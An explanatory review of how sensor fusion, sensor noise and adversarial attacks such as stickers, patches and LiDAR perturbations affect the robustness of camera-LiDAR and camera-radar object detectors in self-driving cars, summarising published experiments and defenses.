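# Extra sensors and sensor noise as sources of brittleness in vision-based autonomous agents

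## Background on sensors, fusion, noise and attacks

Vision-based autonomous agents, such as self-driving cars, delivery drones and robot arms, choose their movements largely from camera images. Many carry other sensors too. A car may have LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, and radar, which does so with radio waves. A drone has GPS, and a robot arm has joint encoders, which measure the angle of each joint. Engineers call each kind of input a modality. Sensor fusion combines several modalities into one estimate of the surroundings or of the machine's own position.

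Sensors make errors, and the neural networks that interpret their readings can be brittle, meaning that a small change in the input, one that a person would hardly notice or would ignore, produces a badly wrong output. These changes can be accidental or caused by an attacker. An extra sensor gives the network more evidence, but it also enlarges the attack surface, which is the set of points where an attacker can influence what the agent perceives.

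### One frame through a self-driving car

*nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) is a public driving dataset recorded by test cars that each had six cameras, five radars and one LiDAR. Every second, each camera took 12 pictures, each radar took 13 readings and the LiDAR completed 20 rotations, so the streams did not line up. To align the pictures with the LiDAR data, Caesar and colleagues triggered each camera as the LiDAR swept across the middle of its view. A frame is a bundle of pictures and LiDAR points from nearly the same instant. Commercial cars carry more sensors. Waymo (2024), Alphabet's robotaxi company, listed 13 cameras, four LiDARs and six radars for its sixth-generation system.

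The camera records color, brightness and edges. It is the only one of the three sensors that can capture the word STOP or the difference between a red light and a green one. Its image is two-dimensional, so the network has to infer the distance to the sign. Cameras also perform poorly in low light.

LiDAR supplies the missing distance as a point cloud, a set of 3D points. The unit on the nuScenes cars was accurate to within about two centimeters. The points thin out quickly with distance, so an object three meters away could have as many as 12,000 points on it, while one at 80 meters had no more than about 100. The points carry no color, so the stop sign appears as a small flat plate on a pole, at a well-measured distance.

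Radar reaches further, 200 to 300 meters according to Caesar and colleagues, and it measures speed directly through the Doppler effect, the shift in frequency of a wave that bounces off a moving object. Darkness, rain and fog affect radar much less than cameras. But its returns are even sparser (at most 10 from an object 50 meters away) and it locates objects less precisely, so a stop sign in radar data looks much like any other piece of roadside metal.

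The car estimates its position using GPS and an inertial unit, which tracks acceleration and orientation and can keep updating the estimate for a while when GPS drops out.

Next, a network fuses the readings. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that combines camera, LiDAR and radar data over time and produces objects, labels and embeddings (lists of numbers that summarize the scene for later stages). Alongside it, a vision-language model uses camera data to handle rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle in the road. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and proposes a trajectory. After a separate validation layer checks the trajectory, the car either brakes for the sign or fails to do so.

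*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of attacks on driving perception, reduces the usual design to perception, planning and control, and points out that each stage relies on the output of the one before being correct. If perception misses a stop sign, the planner gets no signal to stop. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are instead developing end-to-end networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

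### Early, mid-level and late fusion

Fusion methods differ in the stage at which the network combines the modalities. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) divide them into three categories in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*.

Early fusion combines raw inputs or very low-level features. For example, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, projected LiDAR points onto the camera image and filled the gaps between them to make a depth map with a value for every pixel. They made a second map recording how far each filled-in value lay from a real measurement. They added both maps to the red, green and blue channels and fed the resulting five-channel image into YOLOv4, an ordinary image detector, so the network combines color and depth from its first layer.

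Mid-level fusion gives each modality its own network and merges the intermediate features. In CRN, a camera-radar detector that Zhou and colleagues studied, one network extracts features from the images. It then uses radar to guide the conversion of those features into a bird's-eye view, a map of the scene from above. An attention mechanism, which learns how much weight to give each feature, then merges camera and radar information on that map.

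Late fusion combines sensor data near the output. Wang and colleagues' second detector has two complete feature-extraction paths, one for the image and one for the LiDAR maps, and joins them just before the layers that draw boxes around objects. Some industrial systems fuse even later, combining finished detections with hand-written rules. A rule might, for example, match a LiDAR box to a camera box when the two overlap by more than a threshold.

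The boundaries between fusion categories are not sharp. The review *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) gives the example of PointPainting, which attaches a camera network's pixel labels to LiDAR points before the main detector runs; some researchers classify it as early fusion and others place it between early and mid-level. Early fusion lets the network learn from both modalities jointly but needs precise calibration, because a misaligned depth map assigns distances to the wrong pixels. Late fusion is modular, and Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) note in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* that hand-written fusion rules are also easier to debug and to combine with safety measures. However, late fusion loses detail about how the two modalities line up. The fusion stage also affects security, because it determines how far a false reading travels through the network before data from another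 sensor can correct it.

### A grainy image, a muddy lens and a sticker

Sensor noise is unintended error in a measurement, whether random or caused by weather, light, motion or the device. For example, a stop sign looks grainy in an image taken at dusk because little light reaches the camera. Light arrives in discrete packets, so when there is little of it, neighboring patches of the same red paint register slightly different values.

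Now a passing truck throws mud on the lens, hiding part of the sign. This is a corruption, meaning any degradation of the input that isn't intended to deceive the system. The term also covers grain and the artificial snow, fog and blur that researchers add to clean images with software. Waymo (2026) fits its cameras with cleaning systems to deal with raindrops, grime and ice, and relies on LiDAR and radar when a camera's view is limited.

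Finally, someone puts a sticker on the sign, which a driver still reads as STOP. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, describes researchers who used black and white stickers to defeat a road-sign classifier. The sticker may cover less of the sign than the mud did, but its maker searched for a pattern that the network handles badly. A change chosen to make the model err is called an adversarial perturbation.

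Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the difference in two formulas. Robustness to corruption is an average,

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[P(f(c(x))=y)\big],$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $x$ the image, $y$ its correct label, and $c$ a corruption drawn from a set $C$ about as often as it turns up in the world. Adversarial robustness is a minimum,

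$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b} P(f(x+\delta)=y),$$

taken over every perturbation $\delta$ smaller than a budget $b$. Suppose that one grain pattern in a million turns this particular stop sign into a speed-limit sign. The average hardly moves. The minimum for this picture is zero, because an attacker needs only the one pattern.

The pixels alone do not always show whether a change is a corruption or an attack. Motion blur, for example, can come from a rough road or from sound waves that an attacker aims at the camera's stabilizer. Zhou and colleagues count both motion blur and a blur that imitates dust on the lens as "attacks", although neither is tuned to the network under test. A result they report for an "attack" may therefore concern something close to a corruption, and it can understate what an attacker who searches for weak points would achieve.

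### The attack as an optimization problem

Wang and colleagues wrote the attacker's task for a network with $n$ sensors roughly as follows:

$$\max_{\delta_1,\ldots,\delta_n} L\big(f(x_1+\delta_1 * m_1,\ \ldots,\ x_n+\delta_n * m_n;\ \theta),\ y\big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta_i\|_p\le\epsilon_i\ \text{ for } i\in\mathcal{I},\qquad \delta_i=0\ \text{ for } i\notin\mathcal{I}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the clean reading of sensor $i$, such as a grid of color values or a point cloud, and $\delta_i$ is the change the attacker adds to it, which is a shift in color for a pixel or a displacement in space for a LiDAR point. The mask $m_i$ multiplies $\delta_i$ element by element to confine the change to a permitted region, such as the box around a car. The network $f$ has learned weights $\theta$, which stay fixed during the attack. The correct answer is $y$, and the loss $L$ grows as the network's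 output departs from $y$. The attacker tries to increase this loss, which training reduces.

The second line limits the size of the change to each sensor $i$, written $\|\delta_i\|_p$, to at most $\epsilon_i$. Wang and colleagues used $p=\infty$, which measures size by the largest change to any single value, so the attacker may change every pixel, but each by no more than $\epsilon_i$. The set $\mathcal{I}$ contains the sensors the attacker can alter. An attack is single-sensor if $\mathcal{I}$ has one member and joint if it has two or more.

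The budgets in the formula have different units, color intensity for the camera and meters for LiDAR, so there is no neutral way to make attacks on the two sensors "equally strong." A finding that a system withstands LiDAR attacks better than camera attacks therefore always depends partly on the budgets the experimenters chose. For a given network, enlarging $\mathcal{I}$ can never help the defender, since the attacker can leave the new $\delta_i$ at zero. This does not imply that a camera-only car is safer than a camera-LiDAR car, because adding a sensor means training a different network, and the formula does not determine which of the two networks has the lower maximum.

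The formula also treats sensor data as numbers that an attacker can edit. Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues (2020) call this an on-signal attack in *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* and note that it requires access to the vehicle's internal data. A physical attack changes the world outside the vehicle with a patch, an object or a device such as a laser, and it has to keep working as distance, angle and light change. The attacker may want to hide an object, make the network detect one that is not there, make it mislabel one, or fake a signal such as GPS. Masks bring the formula somewhat closer to physical attacks, but a masked perturbation is still an edit to data.

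### What the attacker knows, and how researchers keep score

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows, can change and wants. In a white-box attack, as NIST defines it, the attacker knows the system fully, including its architecture and training data. The attacker can then compute how the loss changes with each input value and repeatedly adjust the input to increase the loss, bringing the input back within the permitted range whenever a step goes outside it. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works internally. The attacker can send inputs and learn from the outputs, or design the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

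White-box tests show how much damage an attack can do in the worst case, but they are less informative about how easily an outsider could do it, so an attack's success rate means little without its threat model. Zhou and colleagues specify a black-box attacker who disturbs either the camera or the radar, never both, and who wants to degrade perception in general rather than cause a particular mistake.

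Most detection studies report damage as a fall in average precision (AP). The detector attaches a confidence score to every box it draws, and the tester picks a cutoff. If a test set has ten real cars, and eight boxes clear the cutoff but only six are right, then precision, the share of boxes that are right, is 6/8, and recall, the share of real cars found, is 6/10. A lower cutoff finds more cars and usually lets in more false alarms. Plotting precision against recall over all cutoffs gives a curve, and AP is essentially the area under it, from 0 to 1. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over classes such as cars, pedestrians and cyclists.

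A detector's mAP depends on what counts as a correct detection. Many benchmarks require the predicted box to overlap the true one by some minimum. Caesar and colleagues instead require the centers of the two boxes to be within a set distance on the ground, and average the results over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 meters. They use distance because a slightly misplaced box around a pedestrian may not overlap the true box at all. An mAP of 0.4 on one benchmark is therefore not comparable with 0.4 on another, and an attack's effect is better measured by how much it lowers mAP on a single benchmark. That drop does not directly measure the risk of a crash, because missing distant parked cars can lower mAP as much as missing the car directly ahead.

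### A witness or a bribe

One argument for adding a second sensor is that it can reveal an attack on the first. Cao and colleagues explain that a sticker changes an object's colors but not its shape, so it barely affects a LiDAR point cloud. They also set out to challenge the assumption behind this argument, which is that as long as an attacker cannot reach every source at once, some fusion algorithm could always rely on the unaffected ones. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) makes a similar argument for everyday driving, where one sensor can keep working when heavy rain or dust impairs another.

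Assuming that one sensor is clean guarantees less than it seems to. Even if some algorithm could rely on the clean sensor, the trained network may not do so, and it may not be able to tell which sensor is clean. When two sensors disagree, there is no majority to show which is right. A sensor can also only help correct errors about things it measures. LiDAR can confirm that a car is standing in the lane when the camera network misses it, but a point cloud contains almost no information about the word on a stop sign, so LiDAR cannot correct the network when a sticker changes how it reads the sign.

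On the opposing view, an extra sensor gives an attacker another target. Khan and colleagues argue that the system also comes to depend on its fusion logic, so an attacker can target the procedure for reconciling conflicting readings. The attacker may not need to compromise every sensor. *SoK* (2025), an earlier survey of sensor vulnerabilities, describes the basic strategy as attacking whichever sensor dominates the fused result. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has made a related complaint that doesn't involve an attacker. Electrek (2025) quotes him asking, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?"

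Extra sensors may still deter many attackers, because attacking a camera and a LiDAR with separate tools takes more equipment and precise timing, unless a single object can mislead both sensors at once. Noise also weakens this protection. Sensors never agree exactly, even when they aren't under attack, so a consistency check raises an alarm only when they disagree by more than a set tolerance. A false reading that stays within that tolerance passes the check.

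## The same object detector with and without LiDAR

Testing whether LiDAR makes a camera-based detector harder to fool requires detectors that differ only in their sensors, and few experiments meet that condition. Wang and colleagues came close in 2020 by building camera-only and LiDAR-only versions of YOLOv4 alongside the early-fusion and late-fusion versions described above. The LiDAR-only model received the same depth and distance maps as the fused models, so one network design could handle every input. All four models drew 2D boxes around cars, pedestrians and cyclists in the front camera's view.

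Wang and colleagues trained their networks on a tenth of the frames in Waymo's public driving dataset. They tested on 202 frames, the first from each validation sequence, because frames within a sequence look alike. They started every network from random weights because they worried that a common starting point, weights learned on ordinary image collections, would bias the fused models toward the camera and lead them to ignore LiDAR.

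On clean data, the camera-only model reached an mAP of 0.322, the LiDAR-only model 0.238, early fusion 0.361, and late fusion 0.350. Adding LiDAR therefore improved mAP by at most 0.039 over the camera alone, a modest gain on the task of drawing boxes on an image.

### Attacking one sensor at a time

The main attacks were white-box and tried to move the predicted boxes off their targets. Each attack altered either the image or the LiDAR points, across the whole input or only inside the boxes around cars.

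Wang and colleagues plotted mAP against the size of the perturbation. Under all four attacks, the fused models generally scored higher than the single-sensor model facing the same attack. The gap was widest when the attacker could alter the whole image. In that case, early fusion held up much better than the camera-only model and substantially better than late fusion. Under the other three attacks, early and late fusion scored nearly the same. Early fusion's advantage over late fusion therefore comes mostly from an attack that edits every pixel the camera records, which is hard to do from outside the car.

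The fused models lead under attack partly because their mAP is higher before any attack. Either one could lose 0.1 mAP to a LiDAR attack and still score higher than the LiDAR-only model would if it lost nothing. The curves show which detector works better under attack, which is what a car maker needs to know, but they don't isolate how much one sensor corrects the other.

The LiDAR attacks were also weak, probably largely because of the depth map. Projecting the points onto the image and filling the gaps smooths out some of the displacement. Wang and colleagues also attacked AVOD, a camera-LiDAR detector that uses a bird's-eye view of the points and so preserves each displacement. In AVOD, LiDAR was more vulnerable than the camera. On KITTI, an older driving dataset, LiDAR attacks hardly affected the early-fusion YOLOv4, and Wang and colleagues suspected that it made little use of LiDAR.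 If so, its resistance to these attacks would not be evidence that LiDAR could help when the camera fails.

### Training on attacked data

Adversarial training is the standard defense. The trainer attacks the network during training and adjusts the weights to do well on the attacked inputs:

$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\delta L\big(f(\ldots,x_i+\delta_i * m_i,\ldots;\theta),y\big)\Big].$$

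The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from the previous section, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. Solving the inner problem properly at every training step is slow, so Wang and colleagues used an approximation that takes a single step from a random starting point. They allowed changes of up to two color levels per pixel, or 0.3 meters per LiDAR point.

Adversarial training normally lowers clean accuracy somewhat and increases resistance to the attack used in training. The camera-only model followed that pattern, at least for moderate attacks, but the early-fusion model did not. After training against whole-image attacks, the early-fusion model's clean mAP fell from 0.361 to 0.200. It also did worse under whole-image attacks than the version without adversarial training, except at strengths where every model failed. The late-fusion model gained some resistance to these attacks.

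Training against LiDAR attacks reduced clean mAP less. For early fusion, it fell to 0.301, or to 0.338 when the training attacks moved only the points on cars. Resistance to attacks on the full point cloud clearly improved, but when the attacker could move only the points on cars, the model without adversarial training performed better than every model with it.

Training models against whole-image attacks made them perform much worse under LiDAR attack. Training against LiDAR attacks usually lowered performance under image attack too, though by less. Wang and colleagues call these effects "cross-channel externalities."

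They then attacked both sensors together during training. Early fusion now did slightly better against whole-image and full-LiDAR attacks than it did without adversarial training. Late fusion still did worse against image attacks than it did without it, and all the jointly trained models did worse when the attacker moved only the LiDAR points on cars.

### Did the detector overfit to the attack?

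Wang and colleagues argue that whole-image attacks are unrealistically strong, so the network learns to be too cautious. In one of their examples, the trained late-fusion model draws a huge box that contains the car but no longer shows where the car's edges are. They describe this as overfitting to the attack.

Some of their results support this. Training with attacks confined to cars did less harm than training with unrestricted attacks, and in joint training it almost always gave better results, even when the test attack was unrestricted.

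However, a model that has overfit to an attack should do well against that attack. Wang and colleagues' early-fusion model got worse on both attacked and clean inputs, which looks more like failed training than overfitting. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) report a better example of overfitting in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*. They adversarially trained a network that judges from video, audio and text whether a film reviewer's opinion is positive. It scored 74.4% when the audio was under attack and only 61.2% on clean clips.

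Their KITTI experiments also complicate the explanation. There, each YOLOv4 model started from weights it had learned on the Waymo data. The clean mAP scores were as follows:

| Model | Before adversarial training | After whole-image attacks | After attacks on cars only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 0.441 | 0.346 | 0.380 |
| Early fusion | 0.478 | 0.411 | 0.441 |
| Late fusion | 0.450 | 0.403 | 0.422 |

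On Waymo, whole-image training reduced the early-fusion model's clean mAP by 45%. On KITTI, it reduced that model's clean mAP by 14% and the camera-only model's by 22%. If fusion itself caused the large drop on Waymo, the camera-only model should have lost less than the fusion model on KITTI. The starting weights may matter a great deal, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

Another possible cause is that training used a single-step attack, while the test attacks took many steps. After image training, the early-fusion model resisted perturbations made on the camera-only model better than before, as one would expect if it had learned to block generic perturbations but not ones tailored to its own weights. Wang and colleagues tried a slower training schedule and saw no gain in robustness, so too little training is a less likely cause. Training against a multi-step attack would test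 the single-step explanation more directly.

The evidence for the cross-sensor harm is stronger because the harm also appeared in AVOD, where training on one sensor slightly improved that sensor's robustness and reduced the other's.

### Why protecting one sensor can expose the other

A small model from Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, suggests a reason. Suppose the right answer is

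$$y=\beta_1z_1+\beta_2z_2+\beta_3z_3,$$

where only sensor 1 measures $z_1$, only sensor 2 measures $z_2$, and both measure $z_3$. For a camera and a LiDAR, $z_1$ might be color, $z_2$ depth and $z_3$ the presence of an object. The fused model can take the shared quantity from either sensor, with weights $g_1$ and $g_2$ that add up to $\beta_3$. Every split gives perfect answers on clean data, so ordinary training has no reason to choose a safe one.

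If random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ is added to one sensor, the expected squared error is $\sigma^2(\beta_1^2+g_1^2)$ for sensor 1 and $\sigma^2(\beta_2^2+g_2^2)$ for sensor 2. When $\beta_1=1$, $\beta_2=3$ and $\beta_3=4$, training with noise on both sensors at once leads to an even split, $g_1=g_2=2$, and the larger single-sensor error is $13\sigma^2$. The split $g_1=3$, $g_2=1$ minimizes the larger error, giving $10\sigma^2$ whichever sensor is noisy.

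If the trainer adds noise only to sensor 1, the same formula favors $g_1=0$ and $g_2=4$. Noise on sensor 1 then adds only $\sigma^2$ to the error, but noise on sensor 2 adds $25\sigma^2$. Training has made the model less sensitive to noise on sensor 1 by making it rely entirely on sensor 2. Real detectors are not linear and attacks are not random noise, but Wang and colleagues' experiments show the same pattern.

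Kim and Ghosh train the detector on the worst single-sensor failure. Training alternates between steps on clean data and steps on corrupted data. In each corrupted step, the algorithm corrupts one sensor at a time, leaving the rest clean, and updates the weights using the case with the largest loss. They tested this method on AVOD, using KITTI's car category at moderate difficulty. With standard training, 3D AP was 72.7 on clean data and 41.8 with strong random noise on whichever sensor's noise lowered AP more. Training with noise on both sensors raised the noisy-data AP to 52.7. Their method raised it to 62.1 but lowered clean-data AP to 67.1.

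Wang and colleagues present their joint training as a test of Kim and Ghosh's proposal, but it perturbs both sensors at once, an approach Kim and Ghosh found inferior. The disappointing result therefore provides little evidence about training on the worst single-sensor attack.

### Other comparisons, other answers

Wang and colleagues' experiment can't settle whether fusion helps in general. Early and late fusion differ by only 0.011 on 202 clean frames, and Wang and colleagues report no margin of error. The late-fusion network is also larger, because it has two feature extractors. The task is 2D, so it makes little use of LiDAR's main strength, measuring distance. All the attacks were edits to recorded data, and the robustness curves don't include attacks that alter both sensors.

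In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) appear to reach the opposite conclusion, that adding images to a LiDAR detector made it more vulnerable. They simulated a textured object on the roof of a car, drew it into both the image and the point cloud, and optimized its shape and colors to hide any car carrying it. The attack was much stronger when they optimized the object against the image branch than when they optimized it only against the LiDAR branch, where it was weak.

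The two findings are compatible because the camera was the easier sensor to attack in both YOLOv4 and Tu and colleagues' detector. Adding LiDAR to a camera-based detector gave the network steadier evidence, but a LiDAR-based detector became easier to attack when it also used a camera.

Yang, Lin and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the 2020 result. Their KITTI detector combined a camera image, a LiDAR depth map and a second depth map computed from stereo cameras. Its AP for cars was 93.5 on clean data. When they attacked one input and left the other two clean, AP fell to 14.3 for the image, 1.6 for the LiDAR map and 3.6 for the stereo map. They found that the detector did not perform significantly better than a single-input model under the same attack.

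Two differences in method may explain much of this. Yang, Lin and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16 color levels, eight times the limit in Wang and colleagues' training. They also edited the LiDAR depth map directly, whereas Wang and colleagues moved the underlying points, and smoothing removed some of the effect.

They also found early fusion less robust than late fusion. The 2020 study found the reverse on other tasks, so the two studies don't support a general ranking. In one test, a network classified the action in a video from five frames, one of them attacked. Accuracy was 22.5% with early fusion and 67.0% with late fusion. They attribute the difference to early fusion letting the attacked input influence how the network extracts features from the clean ones.

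More recent comparisons use less closely matched detectors. *COMMIT* (2024) tested a camera-only, a LiDAR-only and two fused detectors on finding a simulated car ahead, and searched for the angles and distances at which each failed. All four were perfect on ordinary test data. When the car was rotated by up to 20 degrees, both fused detectors still found it with high confidence in every case, compared with 58% of cases for the camera-only detector and 19% for the LiDAR-only one. But one of the fused detectors, FocalsConv, located the car poorly. None of its boxes overlapped the real car by half, while the LiDAR-only detector's boxes did in 97% of cases.

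In *Probing Vulnerabilities of Vision-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Yang, Wang and colleagues attacked 3D detectors in the CARLA driving simulator. A camera attack reduced the mAP for cars of BEVDet, a camera-only detector, from 0.22 to zero. DAL, which uses both camera and LiDAR, kept an mAP of 0.20 under a camera attack but fell to zero when they attacked both sensors. They don't report DAL's score without an attack, so it is unclear how much the camera attack reduced it. Other researchers have defeated 3D fusion models by attacking only the camera, as in *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023).

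How a detector is trained can matter as much as which sensors it uses. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) simulated attacks that add false LiDAR points or delete real ones, and tested them on eight LiDAR-only detectors and one camera-LiDAR detector. Detectors that scored better on standard benchmarks tended to cope better with deleted points but to report false objects more often. The researchers traced this weakness to a common training technique that inserts recorded objects into other scenes, which teaches detectors to report objects that were never really there.

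The backup a second sensor provides also varies by object. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, checked which sensors detected each of about 400,000 labeled objects. The camera was the only sensor to detect 16.8% of traffic cones and 2.9% of trucks. For those cones, LiDAR could not make up for a successful attack on the camera.

### Training a network to drop the bad input

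Yang, Lin and colleagues' defense adds a small network that compares the features from all $k$ inputs and estimates which one, if any, doesn't fit. It outputs $k+1$ probabilities, the last for "all clean." The detector also has $k+1$ ways of combining features: one uses everything, and each of the others leaves out one input. The probabilities determine how much each combination counts:

$$z_{\text{output}}=\sum_{i=1}^{k+1} e_i(z)\,o(z)_i,$$

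where $z$ is the set of features, $e_i$ is a combination and $o(z)_i$ its probability. They trained these added parts on attacked data and left the feature extractors alone, so on KITTI only about 3.3% of the parameters needed adversarial training.

With this defense, AP for cars stayed between 85.1 and 89.8 whichever input the attacker targeted, even though the attacker knew how the defense worked. Without an attack, AP fell only from 93.5 to 90.6. When the researchers replaced the comparison network's estimates with random ones, AP under attack dropped back to between 1.1 and 17.9, so most of the protection came from identifying the bad input. They also adapted the fusion layer that Kim and Ghosh had designed against random noise and trained it on perturbed data, but it scored below 10.

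The method needs at least three inputs that largely agree, so that the clean ones form a majority. Even the KITTI setup has fewer independent inputs than it seems to, because the stereo depth map also comes from cameras. A sticker on a real car could affect both the image and the stereo map, leaving LiDAR as the only clean input.

Much recent work on robust fusion deals with sensors that fail without an attacker. *SARFusion* (2026) describes methods that withhold one sensor during training or route each object to a camera, LiDAR or fusion branch, and notes that many existing methods focus on predefined corruptions. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) adds a small module to an existing detector, improving mAP by 4.4 points in low light. *LiteFusion* (2025) still reaches an mAP of 39.2% without LiDAR input.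 These gains are useful, but a missing sensor is easier to recognize than one that delivers plausible false data. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists few defenses against deliberate attacks on fused perception.

Newer evidence suggests that adversarial training can work for camera-only detectors when the training attacks resemble the real threat, as Wang and colleagues recommended. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on just 500 images of camouflaged vehicles restored much of the performance lost to the camouflage. The test used different camera arrangements but the same kind of camouflage, and because the system had no LiDAR, it could not reveal any harm to a second sensor.

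## Attacking only the camera of a camera-LiDAR or camera-radar system

Wang and colleagues found that fused detectors generally scored higher than single-sensor detectors facing the same attack. Other researchers have made camera-LiDAR and camera-radar detectors fail by attacking only the camera. Most of them tested whether a fused detector can withstand an attack, not whether it does better than a camera alone, so their results don't necessarily contradict Wang's.

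### A LiDAR-led detector with a weak camera

In *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2021) attacked AVOD, the camera-LiDAR detector that Kim and Ghosh had used. Their white-box attack changed the image but not the point cloud. To hide a car, it lowered AVOD's confidence in the boxes around the car while keeping the change to the image small. AVOD outputs only the most confident of several overlapping boxes, so suppressing one can make AVOD output another. The attack therefore kept targeting the most confident remaining box until none were left.

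On 3,000 KITTI samples, this attack hid 94% of the vehicles that AVOD had detected and 97% of the pedestrians and cyclists. A different attack, which made AVOD report vehicles that did not exist, succeeded 89% of the time, even though the researchers had excluded any box without LiDAR points in it. Faking a vehicle required distorting the image much more than hiding one did. Park and colleagues also made a single patch to hide any vehicle, which worked 64% of the time. Patches of random noise in the same places never worked, so the patch did not work merely by covering part of the vehicle.

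They then tested which sensor AVOD relied on by pairing images with LiDAR scans from other scenes, in 360,000 combinations. AVOD still placed 91% of the boxes correctly according to the LiDAR data. It evidently relied mostly on LiDAR, yet an edited image could override the LiDAR data. The attack searched for the image changes that lowered AVOD's confidence most, whereas the mismatched images were not optimized to mislead it.

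Several defenses helped only partly. Training AVOD on Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruptions reduced the attack's success rate at hiding vehicles from 94% to 92%. Kim and Ghosh's training on the worst single-sensor failure reduced it to 87%, or 80% with their special fusion layer. Adversarial training reduced it to 63%. Adversarial training and Kim and Ghosh's methods also lowered accuracy on clean data.

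Park and colleagues noted that Wang and colleagues had found the camera to be dominant in an early version of their study. They attributed the difference from their own results to Wang and colleagues' use of a less capable detector built from existing parts. The later version of that study included AVOD, for which LiDAR was the more vulnerable sensor. This fits Park and colleagues' remark that attacking AVOD through LiDAR is easier, so the two groups disagree less than it seems about which sensor dominates. However, Park and colleagues didn't attack a camera-only version of AVOD, so their success rates can't show whether LiDAR made the attack harder.

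### Patches on the road and on the car

In *Fusion is Not Enough*, first posted in 2023, Cheng, Choi and colleagues attacked six newer camera-LiDAR detectors and the camera-only detector BEVFormer on nuScenes. The fused models relied heavily on LiDAR. One of them, BEVFusion-PKU, had a published mAP of 0.679 with both sensors, 0.649 when trained on LiDAR alone and 0.227 when trained on cameras alone.

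The white-box attack has two stages. The first finds the parts of the image where changes do the most damage. It replaces the original image $x$ with

$$x'=x\odot(1-M)+p\odot M,$$

where $p$ is an adversarial pattern, $\odot$ multiplies the images pixel by pixel, and the mask $M$ sets how much of the pattern shows at each point, from 0 to 1. The algorithm adjusts $p$ and $M$ together to minimize

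$$L_{\text{adv}}+\lambda L_{\text{mask}}.$$

The first term is small when the detector gives every object a low score, and the second is small when the mask is mostly zero. The number $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. The mask therefore stays high only where changing the image lowers the scores enough to outweigh the penalty.

For four of the fused models and for BEVFormer, these sensitive areas were mostly on objects. For BEVFusion-PKU and BEVFusion-MIT, which are separate models despite their similar names, they also covered the road and the background. In the second stage, the attacker uses this difference to choose where to put the patch. It has to go on the object to be hidden if the detector is sensitive only on objects, but a patch on the road can hide many nearby objects if the detector is sensitive everywhere. In both cases, the researchers optimized the patch over many frames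 and simulated how it would look from the car.

The road patch reduced BEVFusion-PKU's mAP from 0.824 to 0.353. This is the study's best-known result, but it comes from one model in one driving clip, recorded while the car waited at a traffic light. The patch was made for that scene, using the first half of the clip, and tested on the second. BEVFusion-MIT's mAP fell from 0.886 to 0.553, while mAP barely changed for the other four fused models and BEVFormer.

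Patches on the target vehicle worked against every model. The fused models' average detection score for the vehicle fell from 0.728 to 0.156, and BEVFormer's fell from 0.955 to 0.095. Both patched averages were below 0.3, the minimum score the researchers counted as a detection. Detection of other objects hardly changed.

The vulnerability to road patches probably comes from the network that processes the images, not from fusion itself. Both BEVFusion models used a Swin Transformer, which combines information from distant parts of an image, while most of the other models used a ResNet, whose filters each cover a small area. When Cheng and colleagues retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a ResNet, its sensitive areas shrank toward the objects.

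They also photographed a printed road patch with three people standing nearby, and substituted these photographs for the front-camera images in 30 nuScenes frames. They kept the LiDAR data from the original frames, in which pedestrians stood in similar positions. The pedestrians' average score fell from 0.672 to 0.217. This shows that the pattern still works after being printed and photographed, but the researchers did not test it on a moving car. They also note that the open-source driving systems Apollo and Autoware combine finished detections, while the models they attacked combine data or features earlier.

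### Why the less important sensor can be the easier target

In a simple fusion layer, each fused feature is a weighted sum of camera features and LiDAR features. If an attack changes one camera feature by $\Delta$, each fused feature changes by $w\Delta$, where $w$ is its weight on that camera feature. Clean LiDAR features add correct evidence, but they don't cancel this change. A small weight protects the output only if the attacker can't make $\Delta$ large.

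Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, made this argument precise for classifiers that take two kinds of input and combine their features in a linear layer. If an attacker changes only input 1, the smallest change that can make the classifier err satisfies

$$\|x_1'-x_1\|_2\ \ge\ \frac{c_1\zeta_1+c_2\zeta_2+\beta}{c_1\tau_1}.$$

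The numerator is the correct answer's lead over the closest wrong answer on clean data. $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ measure how clearly each input separates the two answers, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the classifier's weights on them, and $\beta$ is a constant. In the denominator, $\tau_1$ is the most that $\zeta_1$ can change per unit of change in the first input. An input's vulnerability is therefore its weight multiplied by its sensitivity, which is $c_1\tau_1$ for the first input.

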